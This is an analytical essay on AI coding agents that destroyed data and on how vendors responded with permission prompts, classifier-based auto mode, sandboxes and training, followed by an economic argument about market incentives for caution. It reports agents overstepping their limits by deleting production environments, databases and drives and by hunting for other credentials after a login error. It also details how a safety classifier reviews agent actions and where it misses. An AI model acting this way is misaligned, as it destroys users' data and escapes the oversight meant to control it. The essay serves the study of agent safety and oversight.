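The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their spending, in one region. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

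Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, which adds an approval step for its own engineers but not for Kiro's customers. This fits Amazon's argument that permissions were at fault. The argument has some merit, since a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose deletion.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost data in much the same way in early 2026. He was using Claude Code to manage his AWS set-up through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Terraform tracks the systems it manages in a file. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so the agent created duplicates of existing systems. While the agent was cleaning up the duplicates, he supplied the old file. The agent then ran Terraform's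 "destroy" command, which removed everything listed in the file, including the live course platform and its database, with two and a half years of students' work.

The automatic backups also disappeared from Grigorev's view, but AWS found a copy and restored the data about a day later. He blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, set up backups outside Terraform's control, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and carries out the destructive steps himself.

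Amazon and Grigorev bore their own losses and also had to deal with the interruptions, as the formula for calibrated asking assumes. Neither had to worry that extra prompts would drive away customers. Interruptions hurt Cursor by annoying its users, but Crane and the rental firms bore most of the harm from the deletion.

### Losses without an established response

Google had two widely reported cases in 2025. In July, days after Replit's failure, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. Windows then renamed each file to the missing folder's name, so each one overwrote the one before. Late in the year, an agent in Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, was helping a user with a project when it ran a command to clear a temporary folder. The command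 targeted the top of the drive instead and deleted everything on it. The user had been using a mode that runs commands without approval. Google said it took the report seriously and was investigating. Neither case has an established link to a later change in the product.

The Gemini CLI failure shows a weakness in asking users to approve each command. Each command looked harmless, and a user who approved them one by one would have needed to notice that the first had failed. Requiring the agent to check the result of each step before taking the next would have helped more than an approval prompt.

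More losses followed in 2026. The Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a production environment for a test one in July. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted a finished television season from a server it had been allowed to use.

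Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* gives the time as 103 seconds and adds the word "allegedly". Deleting more than 460 files a second almost certainly required a shell command, which Claude Code's rewind feature can't undo. Reddit users seem to have blamed the developer.

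A month later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. It had already announced the same default for Claude Code on 7 August, seven weeks before the lost files were reported, so the October change continued an existing plan.

### A database tool removes the dangerous command

Prisma makes a tool that programmers and AI agents use to define and change the structure of databases. It doesn't sell agents or models. Earlier versions of the tool had a reset command that empties a database and rebuilds it, which is useful on a test copy but disastrous on a live database.

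In August 2025, Prisma changed its tool to detect when an agent was running it and to refuse a database reset until the user had explicitly consented. Eleven months later, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 would have no reset command. The new version also removes the shadow database, a scratch copy that the tool created and wiped to test changes, and it verifies each step of a migration.

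Madden says the reason is that agents keep wiping production databases. The announcement appeared on 30 July, the same day as Antipov's article, which is tagged "Prisma". A major version takes more than a day to design, so Prisma must have been responding to earlier losses. Madden also had a new product to promote, but the design closely fits the stated purpose. It stops agents from deleting everything through a standard step that they may have learned to regard as routine, although an agent with a database password can still write its own command to do so.

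### Training models not to destroy things

All these repairs leave it to the model provider to reduce *p*, the chance that the agent attempts something unwanted. OpenAI has trained its Codex models to do this. It found that a model was more likely to attempt something destructive when it encountered edits the user had made while it was working. An agent might mistake these unfamiliar changes for its own errors and discard them.

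OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the training. The simulated user made conflicting edits during a task, and the model earned a reward if it left them alone. OpenAI then tested whether models preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions, and published the scores in the models' system cards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they rose as follows:

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
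|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 0.88 |

The improvement is substantial. Because the test deliberately includes temptations, a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the model destroys something in 12% of ordinary sessions. The test also centres on a user's edits to code, and a model could become much better at respecting those edits without becoming less likely to search for a password and delete a remote disk, as PocketOS's agent did.

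OpenAI tied this training to behaviour it had observed in its own models, not to a publicised loss. Its *Auto-review* adds a second safeguard. If the reviewing agent refuses an action as too risky, Codex has to find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. Auto-review therefore prompts a question only after Codex has proposed such an action.

### Who changed what

The table compares the cases. "Not established" means that no change is known to be linked to the loss, though the company may have made a change.

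| Incident | Loss | Who changed something | What changed | Kind of caution | Did asking increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, recovered | Replit | Separate production database | Containment | Only around planning and publishing |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A user's files | Not established | Not established | – | Not established |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Contents of a drive | Not established; Google said it was investigating | Not established | – | Not established |
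| Kiro, December 2025 | 13-hour disruption of an AWS service | Amazon | Peer review for production access | Asking a colleague | Yes, inside Amazon |
| Grigorev, early 2026 | Course database, recovered | Grigorev | Deletion protection, separate backups, manual control of Terraform | Asking, containment and reversibility | Yes, in his own project |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and backups, recovered | Railway | 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Reversibility | No |
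| PocketOS, April 2026 | As above | Cursor, with no stated link | Auto-review | Automatic check | No, it fell |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | As above | Anthropic: not established | Not established | – | Not established |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Database, partly recovered | Not established | Not established | – | Not established |
| Repeated wipes through Prisma | Various databases | Prisma | Consent for resets, then no reset command | Asking, then containment | Yes, until Prisma removed the command |
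| Television season, 2026 | Finished edit | Not established | Not established | – | Not established |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,000 files | Not established | Not established | – | Not established |

Replit, Railway and Prisma, which controlled the data or the dangerous command, made the clearest fixes. Each could fix a specific flaw without making the agent less convenient. The companies that sell agents or models had a harder problem, because no single patch gives a model good judgment, and users most dislike the general remedy, which is to have the agent ask for approval more often. No agent vendor in the table is known to have responded to a customer's loss by making its agent ask for approval before more of its actions.

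These cases are a biased sample. They were included because somebody complained publicly and a large audience noticed, which is also when a company has the most reason to act. The table therefore probably overstates how often a destructive error leads to a fix. It also can't show how often agents destroy data, since most people who lose an afternoon's work don't complain publicly.

Less publicized complaints give some idea of how companies usually respond. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April got an explanation of the documentation. Some weeks or months before the PocketOS deletion, a Cursor user reported in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that the agent was skipping the approval dialog for commands that can discard unsaved work. Cursor replied that this was a known issue. In the sandboxed mode, the list of approved commands had no effect, and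 the settings page didn't make that clear. The company suggested switching to an older version of the terminal tool, which would bring the prompts back.

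## Why Anthropic replaced permission prompts with automatic checks

Anthropic knew that its agents sometimes overstepped, and it responded by having them ask for permission less often. In March 2026 it released auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Six months later, auto mode was the default for almost every customer.

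Anthropic made the change without a public disaster forcing it, drawing on an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Some entries resemble losses that customers suffered later. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic published that last example on 25 March, a month before PocketOS's agent did the same and deleted the company's database.

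Claude Code already asked for permission before such actions by default. Anthropic justifies auto mode by arguing that these prompts weren't working.

### From preview to default

The March version was a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on themselves. Anthropic presented it as a compromise between approving every action by hand and skipping all checks, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Its engineers called it a substantial improvement for people using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

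Anthropic says it added auto mode to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. On 27 May it stopped requiring users to consent to the mode. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or another company's cloud, kept manual approval for longer so that their administrators could review the change. According to Anthropic's release notes, these customers were switched in late September, and the change covered every plan and provider by the 28th. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

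According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some sessions still start with manual approval, including those at organisations using the company's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In late September, Anthropic had some scripts that run Claude Code unattended start in auto mode. It reversed this in a later version, which starts them in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's owner has arranged for approval in advance.

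People who had already chosen a mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. So the new default mostly switched people who had never chosen a mode and were still getting permission prompts. People who start every session in bypass mode can keep doing so, which slightly weakens the safety case for the default, because auto mode's clearest improvement is over bypass mode.

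### What the classifier reviews and blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code immediately runs most file reads and searches. It also immediately makes most edits inside the project folder, and the user can inspect those edits later with version control. Narrow permissions that the user has granted, such as one for a particular test command, still apply, but Claude Code ignores very broad ones that would let almost any command skip review. The classifier checks nearly everything else before it runs, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

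Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. The classifier checks each action against a list of dangerous kinds of action, then considers whether the user authorised it. An action doesn't pass merely because it serves the user's goal. For example, a request to tidy up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

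The list covers permanent destruction, sending confidential material outside the project, weakening security, and changing live or shared systems without review. It now includes Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed Alexey Grigorev's course database. It also includes deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, as happened at PocketOS. Nothing published shows whether Anthropic added either entry because of those incidents.

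The automatic checks can also block an action that breaks a limit the user typed into the chat. If Replit's agent had worked this way, Jason Lemkin's typed code freeze would have been a reason to block its changes. Typed limits can still fail, because Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation in a long session and can lose the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises anyone who needs certainty to write a fixed rule instead.

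When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. Routine prompts return only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action.

### Whether people were reading the prompts

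Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement, compared with the 93% it reported in March. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which avoids the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

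A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, though, because most commands are harmless and even an ideal reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approves around 99% of the requests it receives. To find out whether users read the prompts, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic measured approval fatigue in a study of 1,053 professional testers. One prompt in each session showed a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered, and approving the command never ran anything harmful.

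The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions as the testers' did. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Developers at work might catch more than the testers did, because the testers had none of their own data at stake and a developer may know that a harmless-looking address belongs to a live server. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than they would at work. The size of these effects is unknown, but developers would need a catch rate more than six times the testers' to match the classifier's.

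A bigger limitation is that the study only compared asking about many commands with asking about almost none. No group was asked only about the few commands that a classifier flagged as risky, which would have been closer to calibrated asking. People in such a group might have done much better than 13.6%, since a rare prompt would have been more likely to signal real danger.

### What the catch rates are worth

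The table uses the earlier formula for asking to illustrate what these rates imply. It reuses the made-up action with an expected loss of $10 and the prompt that costs $1. A careful reader is assumed to catch 95% of unwanted actions, and the other catch rates come from Anthropic's tests.

| Who reviews the action | Unwanted actions stopped | Expected loss left | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
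| Nobody | 0% | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| A user after fifty or more prompts | 5% | $9.50 | $1.00 | $10.50 |
| An average tester | 13.6% | $8.64 | $1.00 | $9.64 |
| A careful reader | 95% | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| The classifier, at its March rate | 83% | $1.70 | $0 | $1.70 |
| The classifier, at its rate in the tester study | 89% | $1.10 | $0 | $1.10 |
| The classifier and an average tester | 89.6% | $1.04 | $1.00 | $2.04 |

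Prompting the average tester is barely worthwhile, and if the classifier is already checking actions, also prompting the tester would cost $1 and prevent only another 6 cents of loss. The table leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions, but that cost is small. In the March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Even if each wrong block cost as much as a full interruption, that would add less than half a cent per action.

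The March catch rate, measured on the 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, is more relevant to mistakes by the agent itself. Anthropic's employees had refused some of those actions at a prompt, and others were discovered afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The real cases are subtler than a blatantly dangerous command in the middle of a test session, so the 89% figure probably overstates the classifier's performance.

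The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which would put the remaining loss between $0.90 and $3.00. Even $3.00 is far below the loss that would remain with the average tester. At the March rate, however, careful reading becomes the better choice once the expected loss from a single action exceeds about $8.33. Few commands carry that much risk, but a change to a production database easily could. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and a user in auto mode can write a rule that forces a prompt before a particular kind of command.

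### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

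This evidence comes from people doing real work, unlike the tester study's, but it is weaker evidence of cause because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more work on systems where an error could do serious damage. Auto mode also runs only with newer models, so older and possibly more error-prone ones could appear only in the other sessions.

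The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions more readily over trivial matters, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it graded or how many its monitoring flagged in each mode. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than ordinary permission prompts, but it can't establish that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

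### The questions that people do answer

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which they could hardly do without reading them. They reject 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap is presumably because plans need changing more often than commands do, but the testers' results suggest that inattention to the prompts explains some of it too.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the user will get and comes only once per task. It is also easy to object to, since a user who rejects a plan in Claude Code can keep planning and tell Claude what to change. Many of the 39% are therefore probably requests for a different feature or approach, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a long plan. It does suggest that a vendor who wants a considered answer should ask about the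 direction of the work and include any irreversible steps in that discussion.

Users also objected when Claude Code stopped waiting for their answers. Alders (2026), in a programmer's blog post titled *Claude Code*, describes a change released on 1 July 2026 but not mentioned in the release notes. If Claude asked a question and got no reply within 60 seconds, it went ahead on its own judgment. A user filed a complaint within hours, and it eventually drew 384 upvotes and 143 comments. Anthropic switched the behaviour off by default on 3 July. Alders had Claude compile the timeline, but it relies on public records that anyone can check.

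The episode is a rare case of an agent vendor restoring questions under pressure from users. The change took two days, and the complaint that prompted it wasn't about a deleted database. In September, Anthropic added a timer to a different prompt, which appears before certain very dangerous deletions in auto mode and bypass mode. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code now refuses the deletion instead of treating silence as consent, and the unattended session can continue.

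Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, which users seem to care about, unless the user's instructions call for them. On 28 May Anthropic had also told users that Claude would keep its multiple-choice questions for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself". That could be sensible, since users don't want to answer questions the agent could settle by looking at the code. But neither the 97% figure nor the tester study supports asking fewer clarifying questions, because both concern permission prompts. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable test of whether fewer clarifying questions lead to worse results.

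### Safety or longer runs

The argument that auto mode improves safety rests on how users actually handled permission prompts. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi accepts it with reservations, saying that auto mode isn't entirely safe, but neither was clicking yes without thinking, as many people already did. The experience of Gusto, a payroll company, also gives the argument some support. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one block.

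Anthropic also had a commercial reason to drop the prompts. Its August announcement put "longer-running autonomous work" ahead of catching dangerous commands, and promoted auto mode as a way to leave Claude Opus 5 running for hours. Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight.

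Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). That is a strong selling point, but it doesn't show how much of the increase auto mode caused, because teams that adopt a new mode early may already have been increasing their use of agents. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the extra changes were any good.

The classifier lets more overeager actions through so that it wrongly blocks fewer ordinary ones. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the filter flagged. The filter alone would miss 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raises misses to 17% but cuts wrong blocks to 0.4%, which is 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 850.

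If one unwanted action accompanied those 10,000, and each wrong block cost $1, the second stage would pay for itself only if the unwanted action cost less than about $7,800 on average. A wrong block normally just makes the agent retry, so the true threshold is lower. Anthropic therefore gave up a good deal of protection to make sessions run more smoothly, but it had a decent reason. With the filter alone, a session would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 235 ordinary actions and go back to prompting. Many users would then presumably return to bypass mode, where nothing is reviewed.

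Anthropic could have allowed longer runs more cheaply by promoting bypass mode. Instead it built a second model into the product, and it has since stopped charging most customers for the extra computing, which suggests it also cared about safety. But safety may not have been its only concern, since it didn't make the sandbox the default as well. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, argued for a default sandbox when the preview came out, because a sandbox enforces fixed limits and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to configure and break tasks that need the network.

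The most likely explanation is that demand for longer runs made Anthropic want to remove the permission prompts, and their poor record made removing them defensible. For a typical user, replacing them with the classifier probably reduced the risk per action. Total risk is harder to judge because an agent that runs all night takes many more actions than one that waits for its user's approval.

### What Codex and Cursor do by default

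OpenAI and Cursor offer similar checks, but the three companies chose different defaults:

| Agent | Default limit on what it can reach | Who reviews actions beyond the routine ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox optional | The classifier |
| Codex, as of May 2026 | Sandbox, usually confined to the project folder, with no network access | The user |
| Cursor | Sandbox for shell commands where possible | A classifier, which can refer the action to the user |

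Codex keeps the most human approval of the three. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, where Codex works freely. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox. In the settings OpenAI documented in May, those requests went to the user unless the user had chosen Auto-review.

OpenAI's internal figures show that a sandbox can eliminate most approval prompts while a person still approves the remaining actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask in three. 720 prompts is still a lot for someone supervising several agents, and most of OpenAI's own use of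 the Codex desktop app already runs through Auto-review.

Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review to most people as the safest useful setup. A pre-ticked box switches users to it, and in the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a reply on Cursor's behalf conceded that the box wasn't clear enough about consent. If a user unticks it once, Cursor remembers the choice.

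## The argument that users punish errors enough to reward well-judged asking

Anthropic and Cursor cut back permission prompts partly because users found them tiresome. Users presumably mind losing a database more than answering a prompt, and some people expect this to make vendors build agents that stop and ask at the right moments. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general claim behind this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They predict that people will keep control of AI mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

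To get from there to agents that ask well, five things have to be true:

1. People find out about an agent's failures.
2. They blame the vendor.
3. Enough of them leave, or pay less, to hurt the vendor.
4. The vendor loses more this way than it gains by interrupting users less.
5. The vendor's best remedy is better-judged asking.

If only the last is false, vendors will become more careful, but their agents won't ask more often. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that asking is the best remedy. They expect that if an agent needs approval for every action, users will approve without checking or the product will lose out to a less safe one.

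### Why future sales can keep a seller honest

The economic theory behind the argument is more than forty years old. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assume that the seller cares only about money. Buyers can't check before buying whether a product is better than some minimum, but they tell each other about every bad purchase. The mechanism then works like this:

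1. Suppose competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest seller earns nothing beyond its costs, so it has no profit to lose if customers leave.
2. A dishonest seller makes the cheapest version, charges the full price, and keeps the difference until buyers find out.
3. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum. Nobody supplies the good product, even if buyers want it.
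4. If buyers instead pay more than the good product costs, an honest seller makes a profit on every future sale. A seller that cheats makes one larger profit and then loses those sales.
5. The seller stays honest if its future profits, discounted to their present value, exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

So even if buyers hear about every failure, the seller also needs profits worth protecting. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that buyers pay to "protection money". A vendor that sells agent subscriptions at or below cost to win market share has little current profit to lose, though it may expect more later. In the theory, a growing seller has more future sales to lose, but new customers may not have heard about its past failures, which makes cheating more profitable.

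Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analysed how much extra buyers have to pay. The derivation is simple in his working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Let *C* be the cost of the careful product, *M* the cost of the cheapest one, and *r* the interest rate over one period. An honest seller earns price − *C* in every period, which is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times that amount today. A cheat earns price − *M* once and leaves the market. Honesty pays at least as well when

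price ≥ *C* + *r* × (*C* − *M*)

Suppose a careful agent costs $100 a month to supply, a careless one costs $80, and interest is 1% a month. If customers notice carelessness within a month, the price must be at least $100.20 to keep the vendor careful, a premium of 20 cents. If they take a year to notice, the premium rises to about $2.54. Shapiro also considers features that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as safety features. If customers have only a 1% chance each month of discovering carelessness, the premium is $20, as much as the vendor saves each month by being careless.

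A careless agent could easily go a hundred months without destroying anything belonging to a particular customer. But a vendor with a thousand such customers would have about ten failures a month, and if those customers shared their experiences, they would learn almost immediately that the agent was careless. Reputation in this market therefore depends heavily on whether customers talk to each other. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that better firms can end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones.

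The theory also assumes that a seller can't escape a bad reputation, and Klein and Leffler rule out reopening under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study AI agents that trade under identities they can easily replace, such as blockchain accounts. Such an agent can cheat once, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. A good reputation makes this more tempting because clients trust the agent with more money. Anthropic and Cursor can't change their names so easily, but they can replace the models inside their agents, and customers may then reasonably disregard the old models' failures.

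Permission prompts don't fit the models perfectly, because customers see within the first hour how often an agent interrupts them. They can't see whether it interrupts at the right moments until something goes wrong. A vendor that removes prompts therefore pleases customers immediately, while any extra failures hurt it later, if at all. Similarly, Shapiro (1982) concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

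### Whether people hear of a failure, blame the vendor and leave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a deleted production database is none of these, and the owner will probably notice it within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products have caused. Deleted data is more like a transport accident. But if an agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the owner may never connect the resulting loss with the agent. Even an obvious failure may stay private, because a company that has lost its customers' records has good reason not to publicize the loss, and the vendor then risks losing only that company's business.

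The premise that users blame the vendor has mixed support from experiments. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to hold the developer causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. They also rated the user as less responsible when the story included a developer. They judged a developer that had ignored its test results for profit much like one that hadn't tested at all. Customers who reason this way would punish careless vendors without distinguishing much between kinds of carelessness.

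Other results are less favourable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes an earlier experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When the story included a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongdoing to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another study it describes, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. All these experiments asked people to judge stories, and people who blame a company may still keep their subscriptions.

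When an agent causes damage, the blame often falls on something other than the agent's vendor. Alexey Grigorev blamed himself for the loss of his course database, Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions, and Jer Crane of PocketOS complained about Railway, which hosted his data. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and each firm has less reason to keep its own quality up. Someone who concludes that AI agents in general are dangerous does little to punish a particular vendor.

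Customers who blame the vendor may still stay because switching is a nuisance, because the agent saves them more than the failure cost, or because rivals are no better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, gives some support to the last reason. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for qualities such as consistency and for the severity of their errors. According to *New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, the three companies' models were about equally reliable overall. A customer who switched would have gained little on average, although these tests predate the models now on sale.

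*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out similar conditions for AI companies in general. Market forces reward safety if buyers know how safe a product is, prefer safer products and act on that preference, and if the company cares about its long-term dealings with them. Askell and colleagues doubted that most AI buyers would know enough about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, partly because safer self-driving car companies have done better commercially, but they also want regulation where market forces fall short.

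Their claim about "business sense" covers companies that use agents as well as those that sell them. A company that bears the losses from an agent's mistakes has an obvious reason to control the agent, but it can do so with its own backups and access rules, as Grigorev did, and keep paying the vendor.

### What caution is worth to the vendor

Even if some customers leave, the vendor may make more money by interrupting users less. Extra caution pays for itself through the customers it keeps when

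monthly cost per customer < *q* × *d* × *l* × *V*

Here *q* is the extra chance of a failure each month if the vendor does without the caution. The chance that the customer learns of the failure and attributes it to the vendor is *d*, the share of those customers who then leave is *l*, and *V* is the profit the vendor would still have earned from each of them. Suppose *q* = 0.02, *d* = 0.5, *l* = 0.1 and *V* = $600. Then

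0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $600 = $0.60

so the vendor should spend up to 60 cents per customer per month on preventing these failures. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the incentive shrinks. Among a thousand customers there are 20 extra failures a month. Ten of the victims find out and blame the vendor, and one leaves. The vendor loses $600, or 60 cents for each of the thousand.

Suppose the extra caution means more permission prompts, which annoy one customer in a thousand into leaving each month. Losing those customers also costs the vendor $600, which cancels the whole gain even if the prompts prevent all 20 failures and cost nothing to build.

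Prompts won't prevent every dangerous command, and the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of them. At that rate, the prompts are worth about 8 cents per customer per month, and losing one customer in roughly 7,400 would cancel that benefit. Losses on that scale are plausible because, as Wang and colleagues note, each question interrupts the user, takes time to answer, and delays the task.

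The vendor's condition doesn't include the customer's loss. If each failure costs the customer $5,000, removing a 2% monthly risk of failure is worth $100 a month to the customer but only 60 cents to the vendor. Bigger losses affect the vendor only if they make customers more likely to notice the failure, blame the vendor or leave, which they probably do to some extent. Customers might also pay extra for a careful agent, which would give the vendor some of that $100, but only if they could tell which agents were careful.

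The argument is much stronger if the customer in the example is a business, which might be worth $60,000 in future profit instead of $600. If the other figures stayed the same, caution would be worth $60 a month for that customer. Vendors should therefore take more care over products for large companies than over cheap personal subscriptions.

The other change concerns publicity. The condition includes only victims who leave, while Klein and Leffler assume that a seller loses all its customers after a single failure. The truth is presumably in between. If each failure that a victim blames on the vendor also drives away one other customer on average, the vendor loses 11 customers a month out of every thousand instead of one, and caution is worth $6.60 per customer. A failure as famous as the one at PocketOS could put off far more people, but most failures don't get that much publicity.

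Vendors with valuable customers and well-publicised failures therefore plausibly lose more from users punishing errors than they gain from interrupting users less. This looks doubtful for cheap subscriptions, where even a slightly annoying safeguard can drive away more customers than it keeps.

### Whether asking is the best remedy

A customer who leaves after losing a database probably doesn't care whether a question, a backup or a second model would have saved it, so the vendor can choose whichever costs least. The table values several remedies using the same figures, under which preventing every extra failure is worth 60 cents. The last column shows the monthly loss of customers that would cancel the benefit. The catch rates for testers and the classifier come from Anthropic's tests, while the careful reader's 95% rate is again an assumption.

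| Remedy | Extra failures prevented | Value per customer per month | Cancelled by losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts read by an average tester | 13.6% | $0.08 | 1 customer in 7,400 |
| Prompts read by a careful user | 95% | $0.57 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Automatic check, at the classifier's March rate | 83% | $0.50 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Perfect asking, added to that automatic check | The remaining 17% | $0.10 | 1 in 5,900 |

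If the vendor already has the automatic check, even perfect asking adds only 10 cents of value. The comparison leaves out the computing cost of the check, which could easily exceed 10 cents for someone who uses an agent all day. The 10-cent figure also depends on all failures being equally easy to catch. If the 17% that the classifier misses includes the most expensive failures, asking about those could be worth much more.

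The careful user does slightly better than the classifier. This is the best case for well-judged asking, since prompts might become rare enough that people read them. But the agent would have to ask about the right actions. If it asked about only half the dangerous ones, the careful user would prevent 47.5% of the failures instead of 95%. To match the classifier, the agent would need to ask about at least 87% of the dangerous actions.

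Agents may not recognise danger reliably. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were that they had completed a task. On one of the two benchmarks, most models did no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. The result isn't decisive, because an agent might be better at spotting a dangerous command than at judging its finished work. But an agent that confidently guesses wrong, as PocketOS's apparently did, has no reason to ask.

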